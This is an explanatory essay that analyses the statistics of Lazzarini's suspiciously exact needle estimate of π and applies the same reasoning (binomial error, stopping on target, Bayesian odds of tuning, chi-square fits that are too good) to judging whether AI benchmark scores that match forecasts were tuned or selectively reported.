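# Lazzarini's needle experiment and how to audit AI evaluation results that match the expected figure

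## The needle experiment and the number it reported

In 1901, the Italian Mario Lazzarini published an estimate of π based on a needle experiment. In this method, someone repeatedly drops a short needle onto a set of parallel lines, counts how often it lands across a line, and calculates π from the share of drops that do. *An Application of the Calculation of the Probability to the Research Experiments* reports 3,408 drops and 1,808 crossings, which give an estimate of 3.1415929. This matches the true value, which begins 3.1415926, to six decimal places.

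Doubts about the result go back at least to 1925. The method is sound, but a few thousand drops normally give π to only about one decimal place. Lazzarini also knew the value of π before he started, which made it an expected figure, a number that the reporter knows or hopes for beforehand. A result can match an expected figure for several reasons, some of them innocent. Readers of reports on AI systems face the same problem when a model's test score exactly matches its developer's forecast. The needle experiment is a good first case because anyone can calculate both the right answer and the error to expect from chance.

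### Buffon's formula

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, posed the needle problem in 1733 and published a solution in 1777. The problem is to find the probability that a needle of length L, dropped at random on a floor ruled with lines a distance d apart, will cross a line, where L is no greater than d.

Whether the needle crosses a line depends on the distance from its midpoint to the nearest line, which ranges from 0 to d/2, and the angle θ between the needle and the lines, which ranges from 0 to π radians (180 degrees). In a random throw, all distances are equally likely, all angles are equally likely, and the distance and angle are independent. The needle extends half its length, L/2, to each side of its midpoint, so at angle θ it reaches (L/2) sin θ towards the line. It crosses the line when the distance is smaller than this reach.

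Now draw every possible throw as a point in a rectangle, with the angle along the base and the distance up the side. The rectangle has area πd/2. The throws that cross fill the region under the curve (L/2) sin θ, and since the area under a sine curve from 0 to π is 2, that region has area L. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of a crossing:

p = 2L/(πd)

In 1860, Joseph-Émile Barbier derived the same formula without calculus, in a way that makes it easier to see where π comes from. O'Gorman explains the derivation in *A Terrible Way to Approximate π*. The average number of times a thrown wire crosses the lines is proportional to its length, and bending the wire does not change that average. A wire bent into a circle whose diameter is d, the gap between the lines, has length πd and meets the lines exactly twice however it falls. A wire of length L therefore crosses the lines 2L/(πd)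 times on average. A straight needle shorter than the gap can cross at most once, so its average number of crossings equals its probability of crossing.

Many textbooks state that Buffon threw needles to estimate π. Gorroochurn and Levin (2013), in *On Two Historical Aspects of Buffon's Needle Problem*, found no passage in his writings where he does so. What he wanted was to show that geometry had a place in the study of chance, which until then had dealt mostly in whole-number counts. It was Pierre-Simon Laplace, in 1812, who suggested running the formula backwards. As Lopes (2026), in *Laplace and the Origins of the Monte Carlo Method*, puts the change, Buffon took π as known and predicted p, while Laplace took L and d as known, measured p by experiment and recovered π. If x of n drops cross a line, x/n stands in for p, and

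π ≈ 2Ln/(dx)

### Lazzarini's machine and his figures

Historians know almost nothing about Lazzarini apart from this paper. The University of Seville's *Lazzarini and Buffon's needle* infers that he was a secondary-school teacher. He published in a journal for such teachers, the *Periodico di matematica per l'insegnamento secondario*, with teaching rather than research in mind.

His paper begins with earlier attempts. A Mr Smith of Aberdeen got 3.1553 from 3,204 trials in 1855, a student of the mathematician Augustus De Morgan got 3.137 from 600, and a Captain Fox got 3.1419 from 1,120. Lazzarini wanted many more drops with less labour, and described a machine to do this.

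Clockwork turned a sheet-iron cylinder, 16 cm high and 17 cm across, twelve times a minute. Two stops on opposite sides of the inner wall each lifted the rod and let it fall once per turn, making 24 drops a minute. Inside the cylinder lay a horizontal screen, a wire frame of 8 by 15 cm strung with thin, taut iron threads that served as the parallel lines. The screen sat on a pivoted arm with a writing tip at the far end, which drew a continuous line on a moving strip of telegraph paper. When the rod struck a thread, the screen dipped and the tip rose, leaving a gap in the line. Lazzarini counted the gaps to get the number of hits and doubled the number of turns on a counter to get the number of drops. His own account describes a purely mechanical device, although the University of Seville article describes the rod falling on electric wires. At 24 drops a minute, 3,408 drops take 142 minutes.

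Lazzarini first strung the threads parallel to the length of the cylinder wall and got poor results, with 276 crossings in 500 drops and an estimate of 3.483 for π. He then strung them the other way and ran two series with the same 2.5 cm rod, changing only the gap between the threads.

| Drops | Crossings, 2.6 cm gap | Crossings, 3 cm gap | π as printed, 2.6 cm gap | π as printed, 3 cm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
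| 100 | 62 | 53 | 3.101 | 3.144 |
| 200 | 122 | 107 | 3.152 | 3.115 |
| 1,000 | 611 | – | 3.147 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,229 | 1,060 | 3.126 | 3.1446 |
| 3,000 | 1,840 | 1,591 | 3.135 | 3.142 |
| 3,408 | – | 1,808 | – | 3.1415929 |
| 4,000 | 2,448 | 2,122 | 3.142 | 3.1416 |

The rows look like running totals, though Lazzarini does not say so. One value is wrong, since 1,229 crossings in 2,000 drops give 3.129, not 3.126. The author, the printer or the translator could have made the mistake. The famous figure comes from the row at 3,408 drops, although its series continues to 4,000. That row is the only one whose total is not a round number, and the only one with seven decimals. The paper closes with a short list of the values nearest to π from both series, and gives the error after 3,408 drops as less than one part in five million. This is true of the error as a fraction of π, which is about one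 in twelve million, but not of the absolute difference, which is about one in 3.7 million.

Putting the numbers into the formula gives

π ≈ (2 × 2.5 × 3,408)/(3 × 1,808) = 17,040/5,424

Dividing both numbers by 48 gives 355/113, a famous approximation of π. The Chinese mathematician Tsu Ch'ung-Chih found it in the 5th century, and Adriaen Metius published it in Europe in 1611. No other fraction whose numerator and denominator each have four or fewer digits is closer to π.

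The accuracy of 355/113 comes from the continued fraction of π. A continued fraction writes a number as a whole number plus 1 divided by a second number, which is then expanded in the same way. For π, the whole numbers begin 3, 7, 15, 1, 292. Stopping after one, two, three and four terms gives 3, 22/7, 333/106 and 355/113, and each is the best approximation to π among fractions with denominators no larger than its own. The error is smaller when the first term left out is larger. Because 292 is unusually large, stopping just before it gives a value far closer to π than a denominator of 113 would normally allow. 355/113 differs from π by only 0.00000027.

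Some secondary sources contain copying errors. O'Gorman twice prints 3,048 drops instead of 3,408, which would make π about 2.81. The newsletter *Science Frontiers* factors 3,408 as 355 × 16, which is 5,680. USC Dornsife's *About the Buffon needle* gives the correct factoring, 213 × 16, and 1,808 is 113 × 16. These factors have led many readers to suspect that Lazzarini stopped when the count suited him.

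### The error that chance should leave

A dropped needle either crosses a line or misses. If every drop has the same probability p of producing a crossing, and no drop influences another, the number of crossings in n drops follows the binomial distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible count from 0 to n. The average count is np, and the standard deviation, the typical distance between a count and that average, is √(np(1 − p)).

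For Lazzarini's rod and a 3 cm gap, the crossing probability p is 0.5305. Over 3,408 drops, the expected number of crossings is 1,808.0, with a standard deviation of 29.1. About two in three honestly run experiments would record between 1,779 and 1,837 crossings.

A deviation of 29 in 1,808 is 1.6 percent. The formula for π divides by the count, so a count 1.6 percent too high makes the estimate about 1.6 percent too low, and 1.6 percent of π is 0.05. This is the standard error of the estimate, the typical distance from the true value that chance alone produces. If a thousand teachers had each built the machine and run it for 3,408 drops, about 950 of them would have reported something between 3.04 and 3.24. Lazzarini's error was roughly 1/190,000 of the standard error.

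The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of drops, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many. Reducing it to the size of Lazzarini's actual error would take around 120 trillion drops, which would have taken his machine nearly ten million years.

None of this rules out luck. A single estimate can easily be closer to π than its standard error would suggest. In an example from the online encyclopedia MathWorld, 500 tosses of a needle a third as long as the gap between the lines produced 107 crossings, which gives an estimate of 3.115 with a standard error of 0.267. That estimate differs from π by a tenth of the standard error. Roughly one run in twelve would come at least that close, so nobody would think of investigating it.

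Lazzarini's case is tighter because the number of crossings has to be a whole number. With 1,809 crossings his estimate would have been 3.1399, and with 1,807 it would have been 3.1433. The value he reported is the only possible estimate between these two, so a single drop falling the other way would have left him with at most two correct decimals instead of six. With few trials, the possible estimates are much further apart. Albers (2019), in *π schatten met behulp van kansrekening*, dropped 14 cocktail sticks, saw seven of them cross and got 3.76. Eight crossings would have given 3.29 and nine 2.92, so no outcome of that experiment could have produced an estimate between 3.1 and 3.2.

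### Wolf's 5,000 throws

Half a century before Lazzarini, the Swiss mathematician and astronomer Rudolf Wolf did the experiment by hand and got results typical of such experiments. *Experiments on the Comparison of Empirical Probability with Mathematical Probability* describes how he ruled a board with lines 45 mm apart and broke a 36 mm piece off a knitting needle. He then threw the piece in three different ways, fifty sets of a hundred throws at a time.

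When he threw the needle parallel to the lines, it crossed them on average 21.76 times in a hundred, compared with 71.34 times when he threw it at right angles. In the third series, he kept turning the board so that every position could occur, and got 50.64, close to the 50.93 that the formula predicts. The gap between the first two series shows how much the formula depends on a random angle.

Later writers quote the third series, in which the needle crossed a line 2,532 times in 5,000 throws. MacTutor's *Johann Rudolf Wolf* gives the resulting estimate of π as 3.1596, which is 0.018 too high. The standard error for Wolf's needle and number of throws is 0.044, so his error was ordinary and somewhat smaller than average. Wolf also estimated his margin of error from the scatter among his fifty sets as ±0.70 crossings per hundred throws, close to the 0.71 that the binomial distribution predicts.

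Wolf later published a worse result. Rudolf Merian, a professor in Basel, had argued that a longer needle should give a more accurate value, so Wolf repeated the 5,000 throws with a 45 mm needle, as long as the gap between the lines. The needle crossed a line in 64.96% of throws instead of the expected 63.66%, giving an estimate of 3.079 for π. Wolf remeasured the needle and the lines, found nothing that could explain the error, and concluded that Merian must be wrong. But Merian was right, because the longer needle has a smaller standard error, 0.034 against 0.044. Wolf's estimate was almost two standard errors from π by chance, and about one honest experimenter in eighteen would miss by at least that much.

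### How an AI benchmark score is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, on which developers and outside testers score AI models. Software gives each item to the model, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share of items answered correctly. One pass through all the items is a run. A model that answers 400 of 500 items correctly scores 80 percent. Like the needle experiment's 1,808 crossings in 3,408 drops, or 53.05 percent, this score is a count divided by a number of trials. With 500 items, the score can change only in steps of 0.2 points, and the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points at a score of 80 percent.

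The count depends largely on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts and grading method. A program grades some items by comparing the answer with a key or running the model's code against a set of tests. A person or a second AI model grades others, and either can make mistakes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. Allowing five attempts at each item, and counting it as solved if any of them succeeds, will tend to raise the score without any change in the model.

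Tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, involve even more choices. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations, mentions the design of the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off computer in which it works). It mostly leaves agent tests to other guides and does not cover how to interpret results. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

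Every drop of the needle has the same chance of crossing a line, but some benchmark items are easy for a given model and others are beyond it, and this changes the standard error. Suppose that of the 500 items the model always solves 380, never solves 80, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. Its average score is still 80 percent, but only those 40 items can change from run to run, so the typical spread between runs is 0.6 points instead of 1.8. The larger figure measures how far the score might move if someone drew 500 new items of the same kind. A report may call either number the standard error, so a reader checking whether a score is too close to an expected figure has to find out which one is meant. NIST has since devoted a publication to statistical models for benchmark results and introduces it in *New Report*.

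## How the needle result could have come about

Readers of Lazzarini's paper have explained his figure in four ways. He may have been lucky. He may have stopped on target, which means he watched the running total and ended the count because it had reached the expected figure, 355/113. He may have made the numbers up. Or he may have written the paper for fellow teachers and never meant it as a report of real drops.

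### Luck

If Lazzarini decided beforehand on 3,408 drops, his chance of getting exactly 1,808 crossings was about 1.4 percent, or one in 73. That is the most likely count, and for a binomial count this large, the chance of the most likely value is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, which here is 29.1.

A one-in-73 chance is much weaker evidence against Lazzarini than six correct decimals would suggest, because getting 1,808 crossings gives all six at once. It is easy to forget that the number of crossings must be whole and calculate a far smaller chance. If the estimate could take any value, a match as close as Lazzarini's would occur about once in 240,000 experiments.

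Luck has more trouble with the number of drops. With a 2.5 cm rod and a 3 cm gap, the estimate of π is 5n/(3x) for x crossings in n drops. Setting this equal to 355/113 gives

113n = 213x

Since 113 and 213 have no common factor, n must be a multiple of 213 and x the same multiple of 113. No other fraction available within 4,000 drops gives π to six decimals. An experimenter who chose a total without thinking about 355/113 would have had a 1 in 213 chance of choosing a usable total, and then a 1 in 73 chance of getting the right number of crossings, or about 1 in 15,500 overall.

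People who plan a total tend to choose a round one. The famous figure requires a multiple of 213 drops, and the first that is also a multiple of 100 is 21,300, so a plan for 3,000 or 4,000 drops could not have produced it. Lazzarini's series goes on to 4,000 drops, which counts against a mundane reason for ending on a total that isn't round, such as the clockwork running down after 142 minutes.

He would also have needed luck in his measurements. Lototsky points out in *Some famous, but advanced, problems in probability* that a claim to the sixth decimal requires measuring the rod and the gap between the threads with similar accuracy, which was hard to do in 1901. A rod 0.1 mm too long would have added about seven crossings to the expected 1,808.

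### Stopping on target

Someone who wanted 355/113 could have dropped the rod 213 times, then stopped and published if there were 113 crossings. If not, they could have dropped it another 213 times and checked for 226 crossings in all, then for 339 after 639 drops, and so on. Lazzarini's total is 16 × 213 drops, so on this account he succeeded at the sixteenth check. Lototsky considers this the most probable explanation, but adds that nobody will ever know for sure.

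To find the chance that such a plan works within 16 checks, let u(k) be the chance that the count is exactly right at check k, whatever happened earlier. The same calculation as for luck gives about 0.055/√k. Adding the sixteen values of u(k) gives 36 percent, which is too high because a series that is right at two checks is counted twice. The sum should instead use f(k), the chance that the count is right for the first time at check k.

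Suppose the first success came at some earlier check j. From there the experiment in effect starts afresh, and the chance of being right again at check k is u(k − j). Subtracting all these cases leaves

f(k) = u(k) − [f(1)u(k − 1) + f(2)u(k − 2) + … + f(k − 1)u(1)]

At the first check there is nothing to subtract, so f(1) is 5.47 percent. At the second check, u(2) is 3.87 percent. The chance of being right at both checks is 5.47 percent of 5.47 percent, or 0.30 percent, and subtracting this from u(2) gives an f(2) of 3.57 percent. Continuing in this way gives the following values.

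| Check | Drops | Crossings needed | Right at this check | Right for the first time | Right at least once so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 113 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 426 | 226 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 852 | 452 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 1,704 | 904 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 20.7% |
| 12 | 2,556 | 1,356 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 3,408 | 1,808 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 28.9% |

So about 29 percent of people who followed this rule honestly would have matched pi to six decimals by the 3,408th drop. An anonymous contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Buffon's needle problem* simulated the rule some 65,000 times and got 28.84 percent. The chance of a match rises slowly after the early checks and reaches 50 percent after about 70 checks, or some 15,000 drops, which would take more than ten hours on Lazzarini's machine.

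The same contributor then argued that, because the plan fails 71 percent of the time, the odds are about two and a half to one that Lazzarini cheated at the end by recording one or two throws the way he needed. This doesn't follow, because events with a 29 percent chance happen often, and the odds that he cheated also depend on how likely he was to cheat in the first place, which the contributor left out.

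Still, a nudge of this kind is easy to imagine. In the 1855 trials by Smith of Aberdeen, 1,213 needles clearly crossed a line and 11 were too close to call. Smith counted half of the doubtful ones as crossings, which gave his published value of 3.1553. Counting all 11 would have given 3.1412. Lazzarini's pen and paper strip removed the need to judge each drop, but someone still had to count 1,808 gaps in a line without being off by one.

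The case that Lazzarini stopped on target rests on his unusual total of 3,408 drops. The stopping rule can end only on a multiple of 213, which a person with no target would have no reason to choose. The rule's 29 percent chance of success is not evidence that he used it, because that figure covers success at any of the 16 checks. The rule gives a success at 3,408 drops in particular only 0.8 percent of the time, less than the 1.4 percent for someone who had fixed on that total from the start.

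The table also contradicts the simplest version of the story, in which Lazzarini stopped on reaching the target, because it has a later row at 4,000 drops. If that row is genuine, he let the machine run and recorded the total when it suited him. He could even have chosen the total afterwards, since the same clockwork moved the cylinder and the paper strip, so a position on the strip corresponds to a number of drops. Four thousand drops contain 18 multiples of 213, and the chance of at least one success among them is about 30 percent. It makes little practical difference whether he stopped the machine or picked the row. An AI developer can do either with a benchmark, by ending the runs when the score reaches a forecast or by publishing the run that reached it.

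Lazzarini's choice of gap between the threads may have helped. With the threads 2.6 cm apart, as in his other series, he could get 355/113 only at a multiple of 923 drops. There are only four such multiples up to 4,000, so the chance of getting that value falls to about 7 percent. He may have worked this out before he widened the gap to 3 cm, or he may equally have preferred a round number.

### The other eleven rows

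Stopping on target explains the row at 3,408, but Lazzarini printed eleven more rows from the same two series, and they are also remarkable. The table below shows how far each printed count is from the count Buffon's formula predicts, next to the standard deviation.

| Drops | Difference, 2.6 cm gap | Standard deviation | Difference, 3 cm gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 5.0 |
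| 200 | −0.4 | 6.9 | +0.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | −1.1 | 15.4 | – | – |
| 2,000 | +4.7 | 21.8 | −1.0 | 22.3 |
| 3,000 | +3.6 | 26.7 | −0.5 | 27.3 |
| 3,408 | – | – | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| 4,000 | −0.5 | 30.8 | −0.1 | 31.6 |

The largest difference in the table is about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the 3 cm series, every count differs by at most one from the number of drops times 0.5305, rounded. The rounded products are 53, 106, 1,061, 1,592, 1,808 and 2,122. Lazzarini printed 53, 107, 1,060, 1,591, 1,808 and 2,122.

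Aiming for a particular count at 3,408 drops does not explain this. It would reduce the typical difference from the expected count at 3,000 drops from 27 crossings to about 9, but it would barely affect the row at 200. It would have no effect on the 2.6 cm series, because those were separate drops over a different grid, and none of the printed totals there could have given 355/113.

If the rows are running totals, each series can be split into the stretches between one row and the next. For each stretch, we can divide the difference between counted and expected crossings by that stretch's standard deviation and square the result. With independent drops, these squares average 1, so the twelve stretches should total about 12, or 11 if we take the hit at 3,408 as given. Lazzarini's total is 0.36. Chance would produce a total that small roughly once in four million experiments. If the rows were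 separate runs, the probability would be even lower.

T. H. O'Beirne had reached a similar figure in his book *Puzzles and Paradoxes* (1965). According to O'Gorman, he put the chance that honestly obtained results would all be as accurate as Lazzarini's at about one in ten million. N. T. Gridgeman had written on geometric probability and π in *Scripta Mathematica* in 1960. The best-known analysis is Badger's *Lazzarini's Lucky Approximation of π* (1994). Badger also examined the intermediate results and found the agreement too close throughout. In *Lazzarini eats humble pi (posthumously)*, Corliss (1994) reports Badger's conclusion that Lazzarini probably never performed the experiment.

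If Lazzarini ran many series and printed only the best, he would have needed something like 1,800 of them, at nearly three hours each, to find one as smooth as the 2.6 cm series alone. The chance of so smooth a record in a single series of that kind is roughly one in 1,800.

A better objection is that all these odds assume independent drops. If the clockwork turned the rod a little further each time, so that it swept through the angles in order, the crossings would be spread more evenly than by chance, and the running totals would stay close to expectation without anyone having cheated. A machine that repeats the same motion 24 times a minute might well do something like this. Multiplying O'Beirne's odds together and concluding that there was fraud ignores this possibility.

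### Whether the machine could have worked

That defence works only if the rod landed at all angles equally often, and Lazzarini's own account gives reason to doubt that it did. The stops that lifted the rod sat in lines along the length of the cylinder. A short rod pushed up the wall by such a stop tends to settle against it, parallel to the axis, and start its fall in that position. It may tumble on the way down, but it would probably still land near that direction somewhat more often than others.

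His first attempt fits this. With the threads also running lengthwise, he counted 276 crossings in 500 drops, but the formula predicts 306. The shortfall is 2.8 standard deviations, and chance produces a difference that large about once in 170 tries. Rods that lie parallel to the lines rarely cross them, as Wolf's first series had shown.

Lazzarini's remedy was to string the threads crosswise instead of lengthwise. If the rods tended to fall lengthwise, this should have replaced too few crossings with too many, whereas random angles would have left the expected number unchanged. The 276 could be roughly explained if one rod in ten fell exactly lengthwise and the rest fell at random. With crosswise threads 3 cm apart, the same machine should then have recorded around 2,240 crossings in 4,000 drops. Lazzarini reported 2,122, the nearest whole number to the expected value for random angles.

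The poor result may have been a fluke, since a one-in-170 chance is not so rare, or Lazzarini may have changed something else about the fall when he restrung the screen. But I find the paper's account, taken at face value, harder to believe than the six correct decimals. It describes a machine whose bias disappeared when it should have changed sign, and which then produced smoother counts than any random process would.

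### A piece for teachers

The Dutch science journalist Hans van Maanen also starts from the machine but reaches a kinder conclusion. In *Het stokje van Lazzarini* ("Lazzarini's stick", 2018), he argues that the schoolteachers who read the *Periodico di matematica* would have seen at once that the apparatus could not work as described, and that Lazzarini never expected them to take the article very seriously. If van Maanen is right, nobody was deceived until later writers, who had not seen the original, began repeating the number as a real measurement.

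Others have had similar ideas. According to Corliss's summary, Badger saw the paper as a thought experiment built on the ratio 355/113. A second contributor to the Wikipedia discussion, who admitted having few references, suggested that Lazzarini wanted to show how delicate a statistical experiment is and how much depends on the choice of lengths. Earlier experimenters had managed two or three correct digits, so six were bound to be noticed, and a mathematician who wanted to cheat would hardly have done it so clumsily.

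This idea has some merit. The fraction 355/113 had been in print in Europe for almost three centuries, and a mathematics teacher who divided 17,040 by 5,424 had a fair chance of recognising it. The journal was also for teachers. The University of Seville article makes the same point but still concludes that Lazzarini more likely cheated.

The text gives this reading little support. Lazzarini presents his work as a continuation of the earlier experiments and calls it a memoir on results he has obtained. If he meant to teach a lesson about choosing lengths to suit a known fraction, he never states it, and he mentions neither 355/113 nor the ratio of 5 to 6 between rod and gap. The failed first arrangement is consistent with either view, since real experiments have setbacks and an invented account might include one for realism.

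We cannot tell from the counts whether Lazzarini's article was a teaching piece or a fraud, because the numbers would be invented in either case. The difference is what he expected his readers to believe, and the evidence for that is the tone of a four-page article and guesses about its audience. Van Maanen's reading is plausible, but if it is right, Lazzarini was joking and never told anyone.

### Is it confirmation bias?

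Popular accounts often present the case as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an expectation and look harder at evidence that doesn't. They usually reason that Lazzarini set up the experiment to reproduce a fraction he already knew. Writers who have worked through the numbers mostly describe it differently. O'Gorman calls it a hoax, the University of Seville calls it elegant cheating, and MathWorld's *Buffon's Needle Problem* puts it among the "least believable" of the needle experiments.

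Confirmation bias describes one step in the paper. Lazzarini looked for a fault and restrung the screen when the first arrangement gave 3.483, and he seems to have looked no further once the second gave good values. An honest experimenter can easily do this, and Wolf did much the same when he remeasured his needle after getting 3.079. But confirmation bias doesn't explain a count of exactly 1,808 when the number of throws is a multiple of 213. To get that, someone has to know which totals can give 355/113 and either wait for one or make one up.

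Selective reporting is a better name for the choice of the 3,408 row. It means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Lazzarini could have read his counter at any of 4,000 points and printed six of them, including the ideal one. The name fits only loosely, though, because he also printed the worse rows and the failed arrangement. It also doesn't explain the rest of the table, where the totals are round numbers that anyone might have chosen, but the counts are still too close to the expected figures.

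Fabrication would explain everything in the two series, including their smoothness. It is also the most serious of the three charges, and the word usually implies an intent to deceive, which is absent in van Maanen's reading. "Invented data" is a more careful description. Invention seems the most likely explanation of the table as a whole. Stopping on target is a reasonable second choice for anyone who thinks the machine's drops were far from independent, and plain luck is much less likely than either.

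### What the strip would have settled

The paper gives totals at a handful of points. The strip of telegraph paper, if there was one, held the order of all the hits and misses, and a reader could use it to answer most of the open questions. They could count the gaps up to the 3,408th drop and check from the spacing whether hits and misses alternated more regularly than expected by chance, as the innocent explanation of the smooth totals requires. If there were several strips, they would show how many series Lazzarini ran before he chose two.

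Without the original strip, nobody can establish whether Lazzarini built the machine, whether the rows were running totals, or when he first thought of reading the counter at 3,408. A working replica could test whether such a device throws rods at all angles equally often, and a bias would be evidence against the printed table, but a replica could not show what happened in 1901. Even the original strip would not settle what Lazzarini meant his readers to think.

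## How surprising an exact match is

Lazzarini's expected figure was the mathematical constant pi. In a report on an AI model, the expected figure may be a published score that someone is trying to reproduce, a forecast the developer made from the scores of smaller models, or a target the company announced. It may also be a threshold, a score set in advance at which a decision changes, such as whether the company may release the model, or the benchmark's maximum score of 100 percent.

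Lazzarini's readers could look up π, but nobody can look up a model's true ability, meaning the score it would average over endless runs with the same test setup on items of the same kind. The expected score is therefore only someone's estimate, and it may be wrong. If a developer forecasts 80 percent for a model whose true ability is 76, an honest run should usually come out nearer 76. A score of exactly 80 would seem to confirm the forecast, even though it would be four points too high.

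The closest thing to π in AI testing is the score from guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has a true score of 25 percent, which a reader can work out beforehand. But few researchers set out to match that score.

### The chance of hitting a target in one run

Take the case that most favours an honest reporter, in which the target happens to equal the model's true ability. With n items and a true ability of p, the chance that a single run gives exactly the target count is about

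0.4/√(np(1 − p))

This approximation gave the 1.4 percent chance of exactly 1,808 crossings in Lazzarini's experiment. It works even for small benchmarks. For 30 items and a true ability of 80 percent, it gives an 18.2 percent chance of exactly 24 correct answers, and the full binomial calculation gives 17.9 percent.

The table shows the chance of a match at 80 percent for benchmarks of three sizes. One year's AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 30 problems. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, has 500, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions.

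| Items | Same count, or the nearest possible | Same score to one decimal | Same score to a whole percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 500 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
| 14,042 | 0.8% | 12% | 86% |

Rounding makes a match much more likely on a large benchmark. With 14,042 items, about 140 different counts round to 80 percent. The standard error is only 0.34 points, so an honest run will usually land on one of those counts if the true accuracy is 80 percent. With 30 items, the scores nearest to 80 percent are 76.7 and 83.3 percent, so rounding doesn't make a match any more likely. A reader who finds that a score "exactly" matches a forecast should first check how many digits the match covers.

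All these chances fall if the target differs from the true ability. On 500 items, the chance of an exact match drops from 4.5 percent to 2.7 percent if the target is one standard error away, and to 0.6 percent if it is two standard errors away. If forecasts typically miss the true ability by two points, the chance is about 3 percent.

### Reproducing a published score

When the expected figure also came from a run, both numbers vary by chance. Two runs of one model on the same items differ only because the model's answers vary, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise.

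Let u be the model's chance of solving a particular item. One run then has a variance of u(1 − u) on that item, and the difference between two runs has twice that variance. The average of u(1 − u) depends on how the chances are spread over the items. Wang found that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits many benchmarks well. It is U-shaped, so the model nearly always solves some items, nearly always fails others, and gets mixed results on relatively few. For this distribution the average of u(1 − u) is p(1 − p)/2, and doubling it gives p(1 − p), which is also the binomial variance for one item in a single run. The formula for the chance of hitting a target therefore also gives the chance of reproducing a score. A second run on 500 items has about a 4.5 percent chance of repeating a count of 400.

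The fit is only approximate, and some setups make a repeat much more likely. Developers can lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, or fix the random seed, the starting number for the random choices. If these steps make the answers identical, the model will get the same score every time, and an exact match shows only that the software works. Wang also found that one family of models gave less varied answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings. A reader who sees only the stated temperature would not know this.

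Honest reruns often give nearly the same score. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than one point. The standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points on a benchmark of 100 questions, but 0.2 or less on several large ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two runs would round to the same whole percent about three times in four, and to the same tenth of a percent about one time in seven.

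### Perfect scores

The formula fails near 100 percent, because p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero. The chance of a perfect score is pⁿ. A model with a true ability of 98 percent gets all 30 items right in 55 percent of runs, and one with a true ability of 99.9 percent gets all 500 items right in 61 percent of runs. So a perfect score is often unremarkable, and it does not show that the model never fails.

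Mistakes in the answer key can make a perfect score suspicious. If the key to a 500-item benchmark is wrong on ten items, a model that answers every question correctly should score about 98 percent. A score of 100 percent would suggest that the key was in the model's training data or that the grader was lenient.

### Why a small chance is not enough

On a benchmark of 14,042 items, even the most likely number of correct answers has only a 0.8 percent chance of occurring, so every honest run produces a count that had less than a 1 percent chance. A count of 11,251 is as improbable as many suspicious matches, but nobody would investigate it.

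A match with the target is different because another explanation, tuning, also predicts it. Someone who adjusts the setup until the score is right will report the target far more often than someone who runs the benchmark once. The more tuning raises the chance of a match, the stronger the match is as evidence of tuning. Bayes' rule combines the strength of that evidence with how common tuning was to begin with, and gives the probability that the result was tuned.

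Suppose that 5 percent of reporters tune their results to the target and always succeed, while the rest run a 500-item benchmark once, with a target equal to the true ability of 80 percent. Out of 10,000 reports, 500 are tuned and all of them match. Of the 9,500 honest reports, 4.46 percent, or 424, match by luck. The share of matching reports that are tuned is

500/(500 + 424) = 54 percent

So although a match would happen by luck less than one time in twenty, the odds that the result was tuned are almost even. They began at 1 to 19, and the match multiplies them by 22, which gives 22 to 19. If tuners got an exact match only 30 percent of the time, the probability of tuning would fall to 26 percent.

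The result also depends on how many comparisons the reader makes. A model report may give five scores, and a reader can compare each with a forecast, an earlier model's score, a competitor's score and a round number, for a total of 20 comparisons. If these are independent and each has a 4.46 percent chance of an accidental match, an untuned report will contain at least one match 60 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that a report with at least one match is tuned, assuming that tuners always make one of their figures match.

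| Share of reporters who tune | One figure searched | Five figures searched | Twenty figures searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 54% | 21% | 8% |
| 20% | 85% | 55% | 29% |

The first column of this table is the weak point, since nobody has a reliable count of how many reporters tune. One careful reader might assume that 1 percent do and another that 20 percent do, and they would reach very different conclusions about the same match. The calculation is still useful because it shows them that they disagree about reporters' habits, not the arithmetic.

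Tuning need not be dishonest either. An engineer who wants to compare a new model with an old one may first correct the test setup until it reproduces the old model's published score. This is a sensible way to find faults in the setup, and the resulting exact match is intended.

### Series that fit too well

A long series of near matches, like Lazzarini's intermediate rows, can be very strong evidence, even though a single match is weak evidence. The chi-square test is based on the calculation used to expose those rows, which adds up the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations.

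If the expected figures are correct and the counts differ from them only by chance, the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is how many of the counts are free to vary. A right-or-wrong count has one degree of freedom. Four classes whose counts add up to a fixed number have three, because the first three counts determine the fourth.

Researchers usually worry about a total that is too large, which means the data do not fit the theory. The lower tail of the test, which covers totals that are too small, gives the chance that honest data would fit at least as closely as the reported data do.

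The most famous use of the lower tail concerns Gregor Mendel, the monk in Brünn whose experiments with garden peas founded genetics. His theory predicted simple ratios, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. In the experiment that tested this ratio, he counted 5,474 round seeds among 7,324. The prediction was 5,493 and the standard deviation is 37, so this experiment adds only 0.26 to the total, which is not odd by itself.

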